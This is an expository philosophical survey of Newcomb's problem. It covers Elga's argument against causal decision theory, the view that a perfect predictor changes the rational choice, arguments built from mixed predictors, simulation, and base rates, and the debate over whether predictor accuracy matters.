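In *Confession of a causal decision theorist* (2022), Adam Elga proved that a wide class of theories can't recommend both a sensible bet on the laws and two-boxing in a matching Newcomb problem. These theories value an option by what you would expect on the supposition that you choose it.

Let D be a deterministic theory that you are very confident of. In the bet on the laws, you raise your hand to bet on D and keep it down to bet against it. In the Newcomb problem, H says that the past was such that, according to D, you will raise your hand. You get a million if H is true, and an extra thousand if you keep your hand down. Write P_R for your probabilities on the supposition that you raise your hand, and P_K for those on the supposition that you keep it down. Assume that neither gives any probability to a combination that D rules out. Then:

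1. P_R(D) ≤ P_R(H), because if you raise your hand and D is true, H must be true.
2. P_R(H) ≤ P_K(H), or a large enough million would make it better to raise your hand in the Newcomb problem.
3. P_K(H) ≤ P_K(not D), because if you keep your hand down and H is true, D must be false.
4. P_K(not D) < P_R(D), or betting on D would not be the better bet.

Together these imply that P_R(D) is less than itself, so a causal theorist must give up one of the two verdicts or reject an assumption of the proof.

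In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco rejects the assumption that you use the same probabilities in both problems. The prizes affect what you expect yourself to do, which affects what you think the past was like. You could start with the same credences in each problem and end with different ones, betting on D in one and two-boxing in the other. If you face both problems at once, the payoffs add up, and keeping your hand down then dominates only if the extra thousand is worth more than the prize for betting correctly on D. In *Causal decision theory, context, and determinism*, McNamara (2024) offers a reply based on context and traces the trouble to the standard theory of counterfactuals, on which any different choice in a deterministic world would have required either a broken law or a different distant past.

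## Can the step from almost certain to certain change the rational choice?

Some people would take both boxes if the predictor were 99% accurate, but only the closed box if they were certain that the prediction was correct. This split view conflicts with both main theories. An evidential theorist one-boxes at any accuracy above 50.05%, and a causal theorist who reads "would" in the standard way two-boxes at every accuracy. Anyone who holds the split view therefore has to explain why removing the last bit of doubt should change the rational choice.

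### What Nozick wrote

Nozick raised the split view as a puzzle for himself in his 1969 paper, though philosophers often credit the view to him. He leaned towards taking both boxes in his original story, where the prediction is almost certainly right. He later considers the case where you know the prediction is correct but don't know what it is. He says one naturally argues here that taking both boxes will get you $1,000 and taking only the closed box will get you $1,000,000, so of course you should take only the closed box.

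He then asks whether a two-boxer like himself really wants to say that the chance of a mistake, however small, makes the difference. Would he take one box if he knew the prediction was correct, but both if he knew the predictor's theory went wrong once in every 20 billion cases? He also asks how certainty is supposed to weaken the dominance argument. He leaves both questions open, so it is too strong to say that he defends the split view. He says he is drawn to each half of it, but he is plainly uncomfortable with the combination.

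For the evidential theorist, going from one error in 20 billion to none raises the lead of one-boxing by a hundredth of a cent.

### The case for splitting

If you are certain that the prediction is correct, you are choosing between a sure $1,000,000 and a sure $1,000, and that choice doesn't seem to need a decision theory. If you take both boxes when the predictor is 99% accurate, you can at least hope to be the one in a hundred who leaves with $1,001,000, but you can't hope for that if you are certain the predictor is right.

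Certainty also weakens an argument for two-boxing that Kment sets out and traces to Nozick. According to this argument, if you knew what was in the closed box, you would take both boxes, whether it held the million or nothing. You can be sure of this now, so you should choose as your better-informed self would. But if you are certain that the prediction is correct and you learn that the million is there, you can infer that you will take only the closed box. So if your better-informed self still trusts the predictor, you can't be sure that she would take both.

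A two-boxer can repair the argument by replacing the better-informed self with a friend who can see into the box. If the friend sees the million, she will be sure that you are about to leave the thousand, but she will still wish you would take it. This works because being sure what you will do is different from knowing what would be best to do. The splitter needs a reason to treat the two as the same when the predictor is perfect but not when it is nearly perfect.

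### Is the split view an illusion?

In *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed blames the split view on a cognitive illusion. The paper's bibliography lists Maurice Allais's 1953 paper on choice under risk and Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1981 paper on framing, so the illusion is presumably the certainty effect, a tendency to give certain outcomes more weight than their probability warrants.

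Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between a sure $30 and an 80% chance of $45, and 78% chose the sure $30. They asked others to choose between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45, and 58% chose the 20% chance of $45. Each probability in the second question is a quarter of what it was in the first, so if you value money consistently and weight it by probability, you should prefer the same prize both times.

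A third group faced a two-stage game. They had a 75% chance of leaving with nothing at the first stage. If they got through, they would receive either a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45, and they had to choose in advance. The overall odds were the same as in the second question, but 74% picked the "sure" $30. Apparently certainty can attract people even when it depends on something else happening first.

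The effect isn't universal, though. In a 2008 study of humans and honeybees, also listed in Ahmed's bibliography, Sharoni Shafir and colleagues found that certainty made the safer option *less* popular when subjects learned the odds by experience and could easily tell the rewards apart.

Even where the effect is strong, it doesn't fully explain the split view. Someone would have to underweight a 99% chance of $1,000,000 absurdly to prefer $1,000. More likely, the two-boxer uses the dominance argument at 99%, but the word "certain" leads her to drop it and compare two sure payoffs.

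A more charitable explanation is that a splitter takes "perfect" to mean that the predictor would be correct whatever she did. She may then have changed her mind about what her choice would bring her, rather than about how much weight to give certainty. One could test between the two explanations by asking splitters about the coin that a trusted time traveller says will match their choice. If certainty alone moves them, they should one-box there too, so Ahmed's diagnosis doesn't apply to splitters who take both boxes in the coin case.

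### Mixing a perfect predictor with a coin

An illusion can still lead to a true belief, so the charge of irrationality needs its own argument. One can be made with a mixture. Suppose a lottery, which you can't influence and which your choice tells you nothing about, decides how the organisers fill the closed box:

- With probability 0.98, they use a predictor whose prediction is certain to match your choice.
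- With probability 0.02, they toss a fair coin, putting in the million on heads and leaving the box empty on tails.

You don't know which method they used. Whatever you choose, the contents will match your choice with probability 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.99. At 99% accuracy, the splitter takes both boxes.

But the splitter also thinks that one-boxing is better by $999,000 if the organisers used the predictor. If they used the coin, everybody agrees that one-boxing is worse by $1,000. Weighting the two differences by their probabilities gives:

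0.98 × $999,000 − 0.02 × $1,000 = $979,000

So by her own valuations, she should take only the closed box. Its advantage in expected value is exactly the evidential lead that one-boxing has at 99% accuracy. With these valuations, one-boxing is better whenever the chance that the organisers used the predictor is above one in a thousand.

This is not a problem for a consistent two-boxer. She thinks one-boxing is worse by $1,000 under either method, so the weighted average is also a loss of $1,000. The mixture shows that it is hard to justify one-boxing at certainty and two-boxing just below it, but it doesn't show which of the two you should give up.

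The splitter might refuse to weigh the methods separately, on the grounds that one-boxing is worth $999,000 more only when she is *certain* that the prediction is correct, and in the mixture she isn't. This blocks the calculation, but the reply is harder to defend if the organisers also promise a $2,000 bonus for taking only the closed box when they used the coin.

- If the splitter learns that they used the predictor, she takes one box, because she is now certain that the prediction is correct.
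- If she learns that they used the coin, she takes one box, because the $2,000 bonus is worth more than the visible $1,000.
- If she learns neither, the accuracy is 99%, so she reasons causally. The bonus is worth only $40 to her on average, and she takes both boxes.

She knows that she will change her mind once she learns how the organisers filled the box, whatever the answer is. This violates what the statistician Leonard Savage called the sure-thing principle: if you would choose an act whether you learned that something is so or that it isn't, you should choose it without knowing. The principle must be applied carefully when your act affects the thing in question or is evidence about it, but your act neither affects the lottery nor is evidence about it. The consistent two-boxer again avoids this violation, because she would take both boxes even on learning that the organisers used the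 predictor.

The splitter could reject Savage's principle, as some defenders of Allais's choices do. Those defenders can point to an advantage that a sure prize has over a gamble, such as removing the risk of going home with nothing. It is harder to see what the splitter gains by taking both boxes only while she doesn't know how the organisers filled the closed one.

One decision rule produces the split view and survives both versions of the mixture. Under this rule, you judge each act by the worst result you think possible given that you do it. Against a fallible predictor, one-boxing could get you nothing and two-boxing gets you at least $1,000, so you take both boxes. When you are certain that the prediction is correct, the worst result is $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing, so you take one box. But the rule ignores how likely the worst result is, so you would give up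 a near-certain $1,000,000 for a guaranteed $1,000 because of a one-in-20-billion risk of getting nothing.

Kment's theory takes a weighted average of each act's evidential and causal values. It is related to the split view but more plausible, because it allows the kind of weighing that defenders of the split view have to resist.

### Accuracy as a clue to how the predictor works

A better reason to treat very accurate predictors differently is that you can infer something about their method from their accuracy. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that a predictor could be accurate enough to make the two theories conflict just by using statistical patterns in people's histories and characteristics. He would take both boxes against such a predictor. But he thinks that nearly perfect prediction would require simulating the participant's thoughts. If such a simulation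 is conscious, you can't tell whether you are the participant or the simulation.

If you are the simulation, your choice causes the organisers to fill the box or leave it empty. Suppose you think you are equally likely to be the simulation or the real participant, and either way you want the real participant to be rich. One-boxing then has a 50% chance of putting $1,000,000 in the box and a 50% chance of giving up $1,000, so on average it yields $499,500 more than two-boxing. A causal theorist can therefore recommend one-boxing without changing her theory.

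Neal acknowledges that this might seem to break the rules of Newcomb's problem, since some of the deliberation now happens before the box is filled. His argument also depends on a disputed view of consciousness. Even if he is right, the step to an accuracy of exactly 1 makes no special difference. As the predictor's record improves, you should become more confident that it uses simulation, and one-boxing can become the better choice well before you are certain of the prediction. If you are certain for some other reason, such as the time traveller's report about the coin, the simulation argument gives you no reason to one-box.

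### What a perfect record rules out

Perfection does make one difference to evidential theory, which concerns Levi's complaint about underspecified accuracy figures. In the earlier example with 90% accuracy, two-boxers did better on average than one-boxers, and the same can happen at 99%. Suppose a million people play, the predictor expects only 10 of them to one-box, and 99% of each kind of prediction come true. On average:

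- Of the 10 players it expects to one-box, 9.9 do so and find the million.
- Of the 999,990 it expects to two-box, about 10,000 take one box anyway and find nothing.

One-boxers therefore average about $989 and two-boxers about $1,000.

The example has to be extreme to work. If the predictor expected 11 people in the million to one-box instead of 10, one-boxers would average about $1,088 and come out ahead. As the predictor improves, the reversal requires an even more lopsided population:

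| Share of each kind of prediction that comes true | Most players per million it can expect to one-box if two-boxers are to average more |
|---|---|
| 90% | 112 |
| 99% | 10 |
| 99.9% | 1 |
| 100% | None |

The same reversal happens when the predictor expects almost everybody to one-box. The danger shrinks gradually as the predictor's accuracy rises, but only a perfect record removes it.

Neal replies to Levi that accuracy is naturally stated separately for each choice, since this measures the predictor's skill rather than the mix of people who happen to play. This seems a fair reading of the usual story, and it removes the base-rate problem without requiring perfection. But Neal also has to stipulate that nothing you know about yourself changes how likely the prediction is to be correct given your choice. Suppose the predictor is right about 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers, but only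 half the time about people who have studied decision theory, whichever choice they make. If you have studied it, your expected payoff is $500,000 from one-boxing and $501,000 from two-boxing, even by evidential reasoning.

If the predictor is only almost certain to be right, the evidential theorist must assume that it is as reliable about decision theorists as about other people, and that learning more about herself would not lower her confidence in its prediction. Certainty makes both assumptions unnecessary. A predictor that makes no errors makes none about decision theorists, and if she is already certain that the prediction about her is correct, learning another fact about herself that she had thought possible will not lower her confidence.

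### Is accuracy irrelevant?

Wolpert and Benford (2013) say in *The lesson of Newcomb's paradox* that the predictor's accuracy is irrelevant, which seems to conflict with Levi's point. The preprint, *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?*, calls the stipulation of perfect prediction "a red herring" because, they argue, the assumptions behind one-boxing and two-boxing are incompatible at almost any accuracy. On their account, the one-boxer assumes that the predictor fixes how likely its prediction is to be correct given each choice, while the two-boxer assumes that you can choose with whatever probabilities you like, independently of the prediction.

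To see why these can't both hold, let the accuracy be α for each choice, with α above one half, and suppose you one-box with probability 1/4 whatever the predictor expected:

1. The probability that the predictor expected one-boxing is α if you one-box and 1 − α if you two-box.
2. If your choice is independent of the prediction, these two probabilities must be equal.
3. So α = 1 − α, which makes α one half, contrary to what we assumed.

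The same contradiction arises for any mixed probabilities, whether the predictor's accuracy is 0.51 or 1. You can avoid it only if you are sure to make one particular choice.

The mathematics is correct, but Neal objects to the two-boxer's assumption that the predictions are independent of people's choices. Such a predictor would have no skill, and skill is what makes the problem interesting. But causal theorists don't need that assumption, because they can accept that the prediction and the choice are strongly correlated and claim only that the choice doesn't *affect* the prediction, as with the scholar's gene in Nozick's baseball case.

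Wolpert and Benford seem to conflict with Levi because they use "accuracy" differently. Wolpert and Benford start with the probability of a correct prediction given each choice, and once those probabilities are known, base rates no longer matter. Levi's warning applies to someone who knows only how often the predictor has been right overall.
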